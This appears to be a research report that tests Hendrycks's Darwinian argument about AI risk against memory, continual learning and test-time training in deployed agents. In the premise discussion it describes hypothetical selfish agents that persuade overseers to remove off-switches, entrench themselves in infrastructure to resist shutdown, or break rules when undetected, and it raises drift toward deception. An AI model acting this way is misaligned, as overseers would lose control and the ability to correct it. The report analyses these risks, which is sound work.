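# Learning after deployment: do memory, continual learning and self-modification move AI change inside running systems, and what does that do to Darwinian risk arguments?

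## Two kinds of change and the Darwinian argument about AI risk

AI systems have so far changed mostly by replacement. A company trains a language model, tests it, releases it and some months later replaces it with a newer one. The model stays the same between its release and its replacement. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argued that this turnover is a dangerous form of natural selection. If AI systems differ and the more competitive ones spread, the traits that help them spread will become common, whether or not those traits are good for people. But developers have begun to build systems that keep notes from one session to the next, adjust themselves during use or rewrite their own code. These systems can change substantially without being replaced. Does an argument based on selection among AI systems still hold if those systems learn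 while they run?

The weights of a neural network are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it responds. In this report, a model is one set of trained weights, such as a particular release from a laboratory. An agent is a running system made up of a model, its instructions, its tools (such as a web browser or command line) and any memory it keeps. Thousands of agents can run on one model at the same time. A generation is one round in which new models or agents replace old ones.

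### Stars, giraffes and proportions

The most important distinction here comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who drew it in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (1983) to explain what was new in Darwin. Earlier theories of historical change, he wrote, were all transformational. In a transformational process, a collection changes because each of its members changes during its own existence. His modern example is stars. Every star goes from the main sequence (the long stable phase that the Sun is in now) to red giant to white dwarf, and then burns out. The population of stars evolves because its members age. Lamarck's theory of species had the same form. It held that giraffes came to have long necks because each giraffe stretched towards the treetops and passed the result on to its young.

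Darwin's process is variational. Individuals already differ, some types persist while others disappear, and the species changes through "changes in the proportions of the different types". Giraffes as a species can evolve longer necks without any individual's neck growing longer than it otherwise would. Lewontin thought variational change was very rare. Living organisms were the only case he knew of, and he classed every theory of human history as transformational.

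Suppose a company runs a hundred purchasing agents. In January, eighty of them ask a manager before spending money; by December, only fifty do. Either kind of change could explain this. The company may have shut down thirty of the agents that asked and replaced them with copies of agents that didn't, because those closed deals faster. Or it may have replaced none, and thirty agents learned on the job that asking slowed them down. Anyone who wants to reverse the trend needs to know which happened, because a better rule for choosing which agents to copy will do little about agents that learn to stop asking.

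Lewontin's account only partly applies to software. He describes transformational change as an unfolding of stages already present in the thing that changes, with the outside world doing little more than triggering the process. But an agent's learning depends heavily on the users, files and rewards it encounters, and two identical copies will learn different things if they do different work. Learning can therefore create variety in a population as well as move the whole population in one direction. Lamarck's theory also combined two claims, that giraffes changed during life and that their young inherited the change. In AI, the first can happen without the second, because an operator can erase a year of an agent's learning by deleting a folder.

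### Three conditions for natural selection

A shift in proportions is not yet natural selection. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, had earlier reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and fitness itself is heritable. He later reworded the last of these, and the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explains what was wrong with it. Suppose that tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and that height runs in families. Height will spread even if being tall brings no advantage at all in the next generation. The trait has to be heritable; the advantage does not. In the later wording the conditions, with their meaning for AI, come to this:

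1. **Variation.** Members of the population differ in their traits. Models from different laboratories have different weights, and agents on the same model differ in instructions, tools and memory. Hendrycks expects differences in goals, in planning ability and in the picture of the world that each agent works from.
2. **Inheritance.** Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. A developer can copy a model exactly, train an old model further, or build a new one that imitates it. Hendrycks also counts models trained from scratch, because developers reuse the architectures and datasets that worked before.
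3. **Differential success.** Different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Some AI systems win more users, run in more copies and serve as the starting point for more successors.

These conditions are easy to meet. Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance in 1970, so cultural transmission counts as well as genetic transmission. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. By the same reasoning, two AI products can undergo selection in a market with room for both.

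Engineers make changes to models that they expect to help, rather than random ones, and an agent that learns from its mistakes does something similar for itself. Godfrey-Smith thinks selection can still act on variation that is biased toward useful changes, although it may then explain less of the result. He cites a 1999 paper by Joseph Fracchia and Lewontin that requires variation to be random, and by that standard much of AI development would not count as natural selection. Godfrey-Smith's looser standard seems better for AI because it replaces a dispute about definitions with the question of how much of what AI systems become is due to selection, and how much to someone or something steering the changes.

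He also describes a case in which nothing reproduces, but type B dies of disease faster than type A, so the share of A rises. He is inclined to call this part of natural selection, but not enough by itself. A regulator who ordered half the models on the market withdrawn would cause this kind of change. It would be variational in Lewontin's sense, but it would be natural selection only if the survivors also left successors.

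Lewontin wrote different things about whether this extends beyond biology. In 1970 he wrote that any entities in nature with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, and his candidates ranged from prebiotic molecules to ecosystems. In 1983 he knew of no variational process outside the living world. The two views are compatible, because the rule could apply to anything that meets its conditions even if he knew of nothing outside the living world that did. Hendrycks adopts the general rule without the restriction. He lists ten things that evolve this way, including languages, legal systems, musical genres and car designs, and ending with AI agents.

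### Hendrycks's argument in premises

Hendrycks presents his case in two parts, one about what natural selection tends to produce and one about how far it will govern AI development. For testing it is handier to have four premises and a conclusion:

1. **Competition.** Companies and states compete, and competition pushes them to adopt the most effective AI agents and to cut back the oversight and safety measures that slow those agents down.
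2. **The three conditions.** AI agents vary, later agents resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others because of their traits. Natural selection therefore acts on them.
3. **Selfish traits.** Under these circumstances selection favours selfish agents, meaning agents whose behaviour increases their own propagation at the expense of others, humans included.
4. **Control.** Agents that are selfish and more capable than people erode human control, including control over what the next agents will be like.

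**Conclusion.** The most influential future AI agents will probably be selfish, and humanity could lose control of its future.

The support for premise 1 is largely historical. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites the Ford Pinto. Under pressure from foreign rivals, Ford planned to design and build the car in 25 months, and sold it with a fuel tank liable to explode in rear collisions. The paper also quotes an internal email in which a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry, at that moment, about things that could wait. To illustrate military rivalry, it suggests that leaders facing a 99 percent chance of losing a war might accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction to avoid defeat. Those figures are hypothetical, not estimates. These examples make it plausible that competition can override caution, but they don't show that it always does. Hendrycks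 himself points to commercial aviation in the United States, a competitive industry in which fatalities fell by 95 percent in twenty years under a strict regulator.

He regards premise 2 as close to certain, so the open question is how intense the selection is. He says it intensifies with the speed at which AIs adapt, the number of different AIs and the amount of competition. He is right to focus on intensity, because if musical genres meet the three conditions, meeting them is very little evidence of danger.

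Premise 3 relies on a behavioural definition of selfishness, which requires neither malice nor awareness. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother will then mate again sooner; one estimate attributes a quarter of all cub deaths to this. A gene for sparing every cub would become less common. The counterparts in AI are mostly thought experiments. An agent instructed never to break the law has fewer options than one instructed not to get caught, and will do worse wherever undetected crime is an advantage. Operators will more readily switch off an AI that is easy to switch off, so one that has made itself part of daily operations is more likely to survive. The magazine essay *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the closest thing to an observed case, in which social media platforms kept and refined the recommendation algorithms that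 hooked users and discontinued those that did not. This is selection for a harmful trait, but the companies wanted that trait, engagement, so the case is weaker evidence about traits that nobody asked for.

Hendrycks sees little use in calling all this breeding rather than natural selection just because people do the choosing. He argues that people under competitive pressure choose what keeps them competitive. Godfrey-Smith likewise gives the distinction between artificial and natural selection no theoretical importance within biology.

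Premise 4 describes a loop. Hendrycks imagines agents that persuade their overseers that an off-switch is a needless liability, or that work their way into power grids and financial systems until removing them costs too much. In doing so they would change the conditions under which people choose among agents. Lewontin's 1983 essay happens to contain a notation for this. Let O stand for the organisms and E for their environment. In the classical picture organisms respond to an environment that follows laws of its own:

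dO/dt = f(O, E)  and  dE/dt = g(E)

Lewontin thought the second equation was wrong and replaced it with dE/dt = g(O, E), because organisms change their surroundings, as beavers do when they build ponds. Neither he nor Hendrycks applies the equations to AI, but O can stand for the population of agents and E for the buyers, operators, rules and infrastructure around them. Premise 4 then becomes the claim that O strongly influences E in the agents' favour. That influence could instead work against them. Lewontin also gives the example of white pines in New England, which cast such dense shade that their own seedlings cannot grow beneath them, so hardwoods replace them.

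Hendrycks states the argument more firmly in his lecture slides than in his paper. In the paper, he writes that natural selection "may be a dominant force" in AI development. In the slides, also titled *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2024), he claims that it "will dominate" the selection of the most influential AIs. *The Selfish Machine*, a critique in *Philosophical Studies*, disputes this inference.

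Hendrycks's argument already includes learning, but its role is unsettled. In the slides, he distinguishes three levels of adaptation: an unadapted individual or group can perish, an individual can change its behaviour (as when somebody takes an umbrella because it is raining), or an individual can revise its beliefs (as when somebody learns that rain dances do not work). Only the first sorts a population in the way Darwin described, since the other two are changes within an individual. Yet in the paper he lists rapid adaptation by AIs as one of the things that intensify evolutionary pressure, and he warns that, after release, AIs that adapt by themselves could go through thousands of changes an hour.

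In Lewontin's terms this is transformational change enlisted for a variational argument. That may be legitimate. If agents learn different things and pass them on, selection has more to work with. But if every agent can learn the winning behaviour, the differences between agents shrink and selection has less to work with. The technical appendix to the paper shows the same strain: its stricter version of the three conditions, after Godfrey-Smith, assumes discrete generations and inheritance "without developmental bias". Agents that overlap in time, and that all shift in one direction as they learn, would seem to fit neither assumption. (The conditions are sufficient ones, so failing them does not rule selection out. It does remove the guarantee.)

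### The life of a frozen model

The Darwinian argument applies most naturally to a frozen model, one whose weights do not change after release.

1. **Training.** The developer adjusts the weights on large amounts of text, code and other data, then trains the model further so that it follows instructions. At the end the developer saves the weights and stops adjusting them.
2. **Testing.** The developer's staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, give the finished model tasks, look for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and decide whether it is fit for release.
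3. **Release.** The developer offers the model through an app or a programming interface, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Many identical copies now run on many machines.
4. **Use with fixed weights.** With each request the model receives a stretch of text: its instructions, the conversation so far, perhaps some documents. The most it can take in at once is its context window. It can pick up a user's name or a preferred format from that text and go on using it while the text remains in the window. None of this reaches the weights, and the next conversation starts from the same saved file.
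5. **Replacement.** The developer trains a successor, often with much of the same data and code, moves users over to it and retires the old model. One generation has passed.

Developers do alter the instructions and filters around a model between releases, so a product can be less frozen than the model inside it.

Each release can be counted as one individual. For example, release A's share of a company's requests might fall from 70 percent in spring to 20 percent by autumn, while release B's rises from 30 to 80 percent. The service now behaves differently because the proportions have changed, although neither release's weights have. This is variational change as Lewontin defined it. If B also resembles the model it descends from and its share grew because of its traits, Lewontin's three conditions are met too. Counting a whole product line as the individual would change the conclusion.

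Freezing also matters for safety. People use the same weights in step 4 that testers examined in step 2, so test results keep at least some of their value as long as the model is in service. Hendrycks warns about adaptive AIs partly because they could acquire behaviours that nobody saw in testing.

His main example of evolution outside biology mixes the two kinds of change. Users switched from Internet Explorer to Chrome, which changed each browser's share of the market. But Chrome was also changing on the computers where it ran, through frequent patches and new features such as pop-up blocking. Market share doesn't capture those changes. This hardly matters for browsers, because engineers at Google wrote the patches, but an AI agent that learns during use makes some of the changes to itself.

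### What an assessor has to do

Judging whether such learning weakens or strengthens the Darwinian argument takes several steps, most of which depend on the answer to an earlier one.

1. Identify what changes in a running system. It may be files outside the model, the weights themselves or the agent's own code, and these differ in how long a change lasts and in how easily a person can inspect or undo it.
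2. Estimate how much of the change in AI behaviour happens inside running systems and how much still comes from replacement. If the inside share is tiny, premise 2 can stand much as Hendrycks wrote it.
3. Check whether copies and successors receive what an agent has learned. Learning that disappears with the agent gives selection nothing to accumulate.
4. Work out what learning does to selection. It can level the differences between agents or multiply them, and the effect on premise 3 depends on which.
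5. Test whether an agent's behaviour drifts as it learns, and in which direction. A population of agents that all drift towards deception would be dangerous with no selection at all.
6. Put the answers back into the four premises and see whether the conclusion still follows.

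## Memory kept outside the model: notes, files and stored skills

An agent with frozen weights can behave differently next month because a model's output depends on the text in its context window as well as on its weights. If software saves a note today and puts it into the context window next month, the same weights will produce a different answer. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, has a compact notation for this. Let θ stand for the weights, s for everything the agent keeps outside them, e for a new piece of experience and U for the update that follows. With frozen weights,

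U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′)

Only s changes. In Lewontin's terms this is transformational change, and the individual that changes is the agent, not the model.

### How a note reaches a later session

Most memory systems go through some version of this cycle:

1. **Writing.** A user states a preference, a test fails, or a supplier turns out to close on Fridays. The model condenses this into a line or two of text, or the software simply keeps the whole record.
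2. **Deciding.** Sometimes the user decides, by telling the assistant to remember something. In other cases the model calls a save function in the middle of a task, or a background process goes through old conversations and picks out what to keep.
3. **Storing.** Ordinary software puts the text in a file or database, often with labels such as a date or a project name.
4. **Retrieving.** When a new task begins, the software looks for relevant entries and copies some of them into the context window. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, finds candidates by similarity of meaning, tags or file paths, then ranks them within a fixed budget of tokens (the word fragments that models process).
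5. **Summarising and deleting.** Notes pile up, so the model condenses them, the software removes duplicates, or a user deletes some.

A stored note influences the model only after retrieval, so a full notes folder is poor evidence that an agent's behaviour has changed. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes "memory blindness", in which an agent has archived a critical fact but nothing in its context window shows that the fact exists.

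### Facts, playbooks and skills

The practice of storing facts and summaries outside the context window owes much to *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), which dates from when GPT-4 could take in only about 8,000 tokens at once. MemGPT borrows from operating systems, which make a computer's memory seem larger by moving data to and from disk. It divides the context window into fixed instructions, a small block of notes that the model can rewrite, and a queue of recent messages. Outside the window, recall storage holds every past message and archival storage holds texts of any length. The model moves text between these places by writing function calls, which ordinary software carries out.

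When the context window is about 70 percent full, the software inserts a warning, and the model can save whatever seems important. At 100 percent, the software removes a batch of old messages, and the model writes a new summary from the previous summary and the removed messages. Since each summary partly summarises earlier ones, details tend to drop out. But the original messages stay indefinitely in recall storage, where the model can search for them.

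Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT on questions that could only be answered from earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 got 32.1 percent right without MemGPT and 92.5 percent with it. The baseline had only a lossy summary of the five earlier sessions, while MemGPT could search the full transcript, so the result mostly shows the value of keeping the record. The test also measures recall, which is different from doing later work better. MemGPT has since become the Letta platform, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026).

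Other agents edit their own instruction files. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls such a file a playbook. Its method, ACE, divides the work into three roles, and in the main experiments the same model plays all of them. The Generator attempts a task and notes which playbook entries helped or misled it. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and extracts lessons. The Curator turns the lessons into short entries, which conventional code merges into the file. Each entry has an identifier and counters for how often it was helpful or harmful. The code also removes near-duplicate entries by comparing numerical representations of their meaning.

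This bookkeeping is meant to prevent a failure that Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. They observed it in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which a model rewrites the entire file at every step. By step 60 the file had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. At the next step the model shortened the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the agent scored with no file.

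A skill library stores procedures, as written advice or as code. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), a coding agent repairs programs, uses the feedback to revise a skill written in ordinary language, and retrieves that skill for later repairs. Choosing which skill to use for a task is difficult. For example, a rule learned from bugs at the boundaries of a range may be retrieved for a bug about ordering. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), the stored skills are methods for writing context files, so the agent can improve how it takes notes as well as the notes themselves. The paper reports that this method needed 4.8 times fewer practice runs than ACE to reach higher accuracy in training.

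### What ChatGPT and Claude remember

Commercial assistants mostly remember things about the user. According to Anthropic's support site, Claude saves memories as separate topics during a conversation, and a user can also tell it to remember something. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes memory as on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans. On Team and Enterprise plans, it is off until an owner turns it on. Claude doesn't save topics such as health, religion or politics unless the user allows it, and even then it doesn't store government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status. Users can edit or delete each topic in the settings, as Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* shows. Each project has a separate memory. On paid plans, Claude can also search old conversations, so a fact may still be on record after its topic is deleted.

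ChatGPT has saved memories, which stay until the user deletes them, and also draws on details from past chats. OpenAI says these details can change over time as ChatGPT updates what it treats as useful to remember. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, correct it, delete everything or switch memory off. AI Toolbox, a third-party guide that checked OpenAI's help pages in September 2026, adds that the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. It also says the available controls vary by plan, region, platform and workspace, so an assessor should check each account's settings.

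Turning off saved memory doesn't delete anything. According to OpenAI, to remove a fact a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where the fact first came up, and any other source that contains it, including files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

OpenAI also reports that ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9 percent in 2025 to 82.8 percent in 2026, figures quoted in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The company credits a new memory architecture. So although each user's assistant changes as it accumulates notes, it got better at using them because engineers replaced a component.

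### How much stored experience improves later work

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated applications such as email and file storage. An agent built on the model DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 42.4 percent on average without a playbook. It scored 56.1 percent when it built a playbook during the test, learning only from whether its code ran successfully, and 59.5 percent when it started with a playbook from earlier training tasks.

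The time and money needed for learning depend on the method. On FiNER, a test of labelling items in financial documents, ACE's learning took about an hour and a half and cost $2.90, against 18 hours and $17.70 for Dynamic Cheatsheet. But ACE depends on good feedback. When the researchers withheld the correct answers, its accuracy on FiNER while learning on the job was 67.3 percent, lower than the 70.7 percent achieved with no playbook.

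A fair measure of learning has to separate what an agent gained from experience from what it could already do. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once without. They then calculate

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25 percent. The benchmark covers six kinds of work, including database queries, sales forecasting and poker. Each has a hidden structure that an agent can discover only by doing the work. These are some of the results:

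| System | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code (a coding agent) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 (automatic extraction and retrieval of memories) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |

The simplest method, keeping the whole transcript in context, gave the best result. It beat ACE but roughly tied with Mem0 when both used GPT-5.4. Asawa and colleagues conclude more broadly that it beats systems dedicated to managing memory.

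ACE's poor result here is compatible with its success on AppWorld, where its rise from 42.4 to 56.1 percent is a gain of about 24 percent by the same formula. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and ACE's inventors reported the AppWorld figure themselves. The value of a playbook probably varies a great deal from one kind of work to another. Even the best system in Continual Learning Bench learned very little in three of the six domains.

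Giving an agent its full history works only while that history fits in the model's context window. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on linked sessions in which later steps depend on earlier ones, such as buying a camera and then a lens that fits it. With a small GPT-5-series model, five dedicated memory systems completed between 12 and 14 percent of tasks on average, against 16 percent when the agent received the full history. The memory systems were also slower, taking 99 to 133 seconds per subtask against 74. But in web research, where a single session's record can exceed 120,000 tokens, the full-history agent solved 6 percent of tasks, the memory systems 10 to 24 percent, and plain keyword search over past records 28 percent. *MemoryArena* did not test an agent with no memory, so its results don't measure how much memory itself helps.

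The more recent *Continual Learning Exam* sets 120 professional tasks of five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the levels when it could revise failed work once, but finished only 23.3 percent of the tasks. The run cost about $721 and took 59 hours. The agent passed the first level in 86 percent of tasks, and then passed 66, 69, 85 and 70 percent of the later levels that it reached. The low completion rate doesn't show that it retained little, because having to pass five levels in a row would produce a low rate even if the agent forgot nothing. The pass rates at later levels don't show good retention either, because the tasks it stayed in longest were probably the easier ones. The paper acknowledges that isolating retained knowledge would require a matched run with memory reset before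 each task.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) claims that current agents "cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments". The qualifier "reliably" matters because agents do carry something forward, as all twelve systems in the main results of Continual Learning Bench had a positive gain. But the gains ranged from 6 to 25 percent over sequences of a few dozen problems, which are too short to extrapolate to a year of work.

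### A correct rule in the wrong place

One task in Continual Learning Bench uses a product database that lists electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars. Suppose an agent looks up a pair of headphones, finds 2499 and reports a price of $2,499. After receiving feedback that this is wrong, it investigates and saves the note "Prices in this database are in cents. Divide by 100." In its next session, it retrieves the note and prices a camera correctly. Then a user asks about a kettle, which the database lists in dollars at 24.99. The agent follows its note, divides by 100 and wrongly reports a price of 25 cents.

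| Part of the system | After the headphones error | During the kettle error |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Developer's instructions and tools | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Stored notes | One new rule | No further change |
| Context window | Headphones question and feedback | Kettle question and retrieved rule |
| Behaviour | Correct on electronics | Wrong on kitchen goods |

Without the note, the agent would probably have read 24.99 as dollars and got the kettle's price right. The note's rule is too broad, and a person can fix it by adding "electronics only", without retraining the model. Even a well-scoped rule can become outdated, as when the benchmark's database changes format halfway through. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often keep early mistaken beliefs despite feedback that their answers are wrong.

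This also weakens the safety advantage of frozen weights. If testers examined the model with an empty memory, they did not examine the agent that now consults several hundred notes. Drift tests are needed to determine whether such notes push behaviour in a harmful direction.

### Checking whether a change lasts

An assessor who notices that an agent has changed should find out where the change resides. Three checks will usually settle it.

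An evaluator can test whether a change in an agent survives into a new session by opening one with the same model, instructions and tools. The evaluator presents a case in which the change should matter, first with memory on and then with memory off, and repeats both several times because outputs vary. A difference between the two conditions is the effect of memory. If the change has disappeared in both, it existed only in the old context window. *Harness the Memory* (2026) suggests a harder version, in which a fact changes between sessions and the agent has to use the newer value.

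**Does it survive a deletion?** An evaluator can test this by removing the note and running the fresh session again. If the behaviour persists, another copy may exist, perhaps in MemGPT's recall storage or in an old ChatGPT conversation. The memory-off runs show whether the model would have behaved that way regardless. Zhang and colleagues suggest that readable playbooks could let people remove selected knowledge, but leave this for future work.

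The cleanest way to test whether a learned behaviour survives a swap of the underlying model is to run the old model and the new one, each with and without the files. If the behaviour appears in both models with the files and in neither without them, the change is in the files.

There is little evidence on how well stored memory works after an operator replaces the model that uses it. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) points out that deployed agents routinely receive new models, while the benchmarks it reviews keep the system fixed during a run. Zhang and colleagues got good results from ACE with three other models, but each model built its own playbook, so the results don't show that a playbook built by one model works for another. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* moved finished context files from strong models to weaker ones. Performance fell, but by 4 to 7 percent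 less than with earlier methods. Moving memories between companies' products is even less dependable. Anthropic calls its import feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work.

The model swap matters most for the Darwinian argument. When memory is empty, retiring a model ends whatever its agents learned, and each release starts a new generation without it. When the files carry over, the same agent continues with new weights. The wrong 25-cent price for the kettle then stays in the notes until somebody corrects it, even if the new model is much better.

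## Updating the weights of a running model

An agent's notes can outlast its model because they sit in a separate file. Developers can also try to put what an agent learns into the model itself. With θ for the weights, s for everything stored outside them and e for a new experience, as before, the update becomes

U(θ, s, e) = (θ′, s)

Updating a running model's weights is much harder to do well than saving a note. Adding a note leaves the existing notes unchanged, but most weights affect many of a model's answers, so a change that fixes one answer can make others worse.

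### One weight, two tasks

Developers train networks by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the network's output is. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises, and the training software moves each weight a small step the other way.

A hypothetical model has a single weight, w. Its loss on task A is (w − 4)², which is lowest at w = 4, and its loss on task B is (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. Training on A has brought w to 4, and the developer now trains on B alone. The gradient of B's loss is 2(w − 1), which is 6 at w = 4. With a step size of 0.25, the first step takes w to 4 − 0.25 × 6 = 2.5.

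| | w | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| One step on B | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Two steps on B | 1.75 | 5.06 | 0.56 |
| Three steps on B | 1.375 | 6.89 | 0.14 |

After three steps, the model has nearly learned B, but its performance on A is ruined. Researchers use the term catastrophic forgetting when training on new material badly damages performance on old material. With one weight, some damage is unavoidable. A real network has billions of weights, and often some setting of them suits both tasks. The developer could find it by training on both at once, but when the data contain only B, nothing steers gradient descent toward that setting. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that language models typically suffer double-digit losses of accuracy on earlier tasks.

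A second problem is loss of plasticity. A network that has trained for a long time can become worse at learning anything new, even if it remembers what it learned before. For example, an agent might remember last month's customers, unlike one with the first problem, but be slow to learn about new ones.

### Networks that stop learning

Psychologists had noticed loss of plasticity in small networks around 2000, but it became widely known through *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues turned the photo collection ImageNet into a long series of two-way choices, such as cats against houses and then stop signs against school buses. The tasks stay about equally hard, so falling scores on new tasks mean the networks are getting worse at learning. The networks got up to 88 percent right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they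 did little better than a simple linear model, and sometimes worse.

The same thing happened with other networks. One learned to recognise 100 kinds of image, five kinds at a time. At first it was more accurate than a network retrained from scratch at each stage, but its relative accuracy began to fall after 40 kinds, and it finished 5 percent less accurate. A simulated ant learned to walk by reinforcement learning, in which the software strengthens behaviour that earns reward. Even when the ground never changed, the ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode, and most units in its network were dormant.

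Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny proportion of the least-used units to random values at every training step. This is a small variational process inside a single network, since new random units replace little-used ones while useful units stay. It kept the networks able to learn for as long as the experiments ran. On the ImageNet tasks, a simple penalty on large weights also worked.

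They did not test large language models, which were too expensive for a systematic study. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, have since tried GPT-style models of modest size. They trained each model on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens per language. After each rotation they made a copy, trained the copy on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly it learned and threw it away. All eight models, from 5 million to 314 million parameters (weights, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary), eventually got slower at learning Vietnamese. The smallest started to decline after one rotation, while a model with 83 million parameters lasted seven. The researchers fitted this rule to the results:

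T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

T is the number of language blocks before the decline starts, and P is the number of parameters. By this rule, a model ten times larger trains on about 6.7 times as many blocks before declining. A model with 1 billion parameters would start to decline after about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion parameters after about 9 trillion tokens. These figures are extrapolated from much smaller models, some of which fit the rule poorly.

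An agent that trained on a million tokens a day would need about 4,900 years to reach 1.8 trillion tokens. So if the rule roughly holds, loss of plasticity is a minor worry for a model that learns from one user and a more serious one for a shared model that trains on all users' data. But the ant's network failed after far less experience, which is a reason for caution.

Researchers disagree about what causes the decline. Abrupt changes of task cannot be the only cause, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found the decline in three small models trained on all eight languages mixed together. Prakash, He and colleagues, in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, report that the loss surface becomes nearly flat in most directions just before a network fails on a new task, which leaves gradient descent with little slope to follow. Restarting from random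 weights restores plasticity but erases what the model knew. In tests on language models, *FIRE* (2026) found that this loss of knowledge outweighed the benefit of restored plasticity.

### One step of test-time training

Test-time training applies gradient descent during use. The text that the model is reading supplies the lessons, because each next word is a question whose answer arrives a moment later. The update is

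new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss on the current input

Suppose a model is reading a detective story and has reached the word "Inspector". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the next word can only be Vale or Cole and that one weight, w, sets the probability of Vale at 1/(1 + e^(−w)).

1. **Predict.** The weight is 0, so the model gives Vale a probability of 50 percent.
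2. **Compare.** The next word turns out to be Vale. The loss is −ln(0.5), or 0.69.
3. **Find the gradient.** For this loss it is the predicted probability minus 1, or −0.5. The negative sign means that raising w would reduce the loss.
4. **Update.** With a step size of 0.4, the new weight is 0 − 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.2.
5. **Carry on reading.** At the next "Inspector", the model gives Vale 55 percent, and its loss if Vale appears is 0.60.

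The name could now leave the context window and still influence the model's predictions.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, got weight updates to work in running models of up to 3 billion parameters. Their method, TTT-E2E, makes one update per thousand tokens rather than one per word, which is faster and more stable. It changes only some layers in the last quarter of the network and places a fixed layer beside each changing one to protect what the model learned in training. During ordinary training, the developers rehearse these updates and choose starting weights that perform well after them rather than before.

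They compared TTT-E2E with six alternatives. The main one was full attention, the standard design, in which a model uses every earlier token. The others were attention over a sliding window of recent tokens, a mixture of this and full attention, two recurrent designs (Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet), and an earlier form of test-time training. With 3 billion parameters and texts of 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than full attention and ran 2.7 times faster.

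TTT-E2E was much worse than full attention at finding details. It retrieved a pass-key hidden in 128,000 tokens of text 6 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for full attention. This suggests that the weight updates store the general character of a text but lose most of its details. An agent built this way might learn a company's writing style through weight updates, but it would still need a notes file for a supplier's phone number.

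### Titans, Hope and different speeds of change

The Titans design, from Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, confines the learning to a separate part of the model. Attention handles recent text, a set of fixed weights holds knowledge about the task, and a small memory network changes its own weights as the model reads. The memory network learns to produce a piece of content when it receives the matching cue. Its update has two parts:

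S_new = a × S_old − b × gradient of the memory's loss on the current input

M_new = M_old + S_new

M stands for the memory network's weights. The gradient measures surprise, since it is large when the input differs from what the memory already holds. S carries some of that surprise forward, so the memory also stores what comes just after an unexpected event. The model sets a and b according to the input, and a decay mechanism removes old content when space runs short.

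Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans beat recent recurrent models, and Transformers (the standard architecture of language models) with the same context window, on tasks that included modelling language and DNA sequences. They also report that it works on inputs of more than 2 million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, broadly confirmed that the memory helps, with results that matched or beat competitive baselines. But updating the memory was not enough for meaningful learning during use when the rest of the model stayed frozen. This seriously limits the prospect of adding such a memory to an existing model so that it can learn after deployment.

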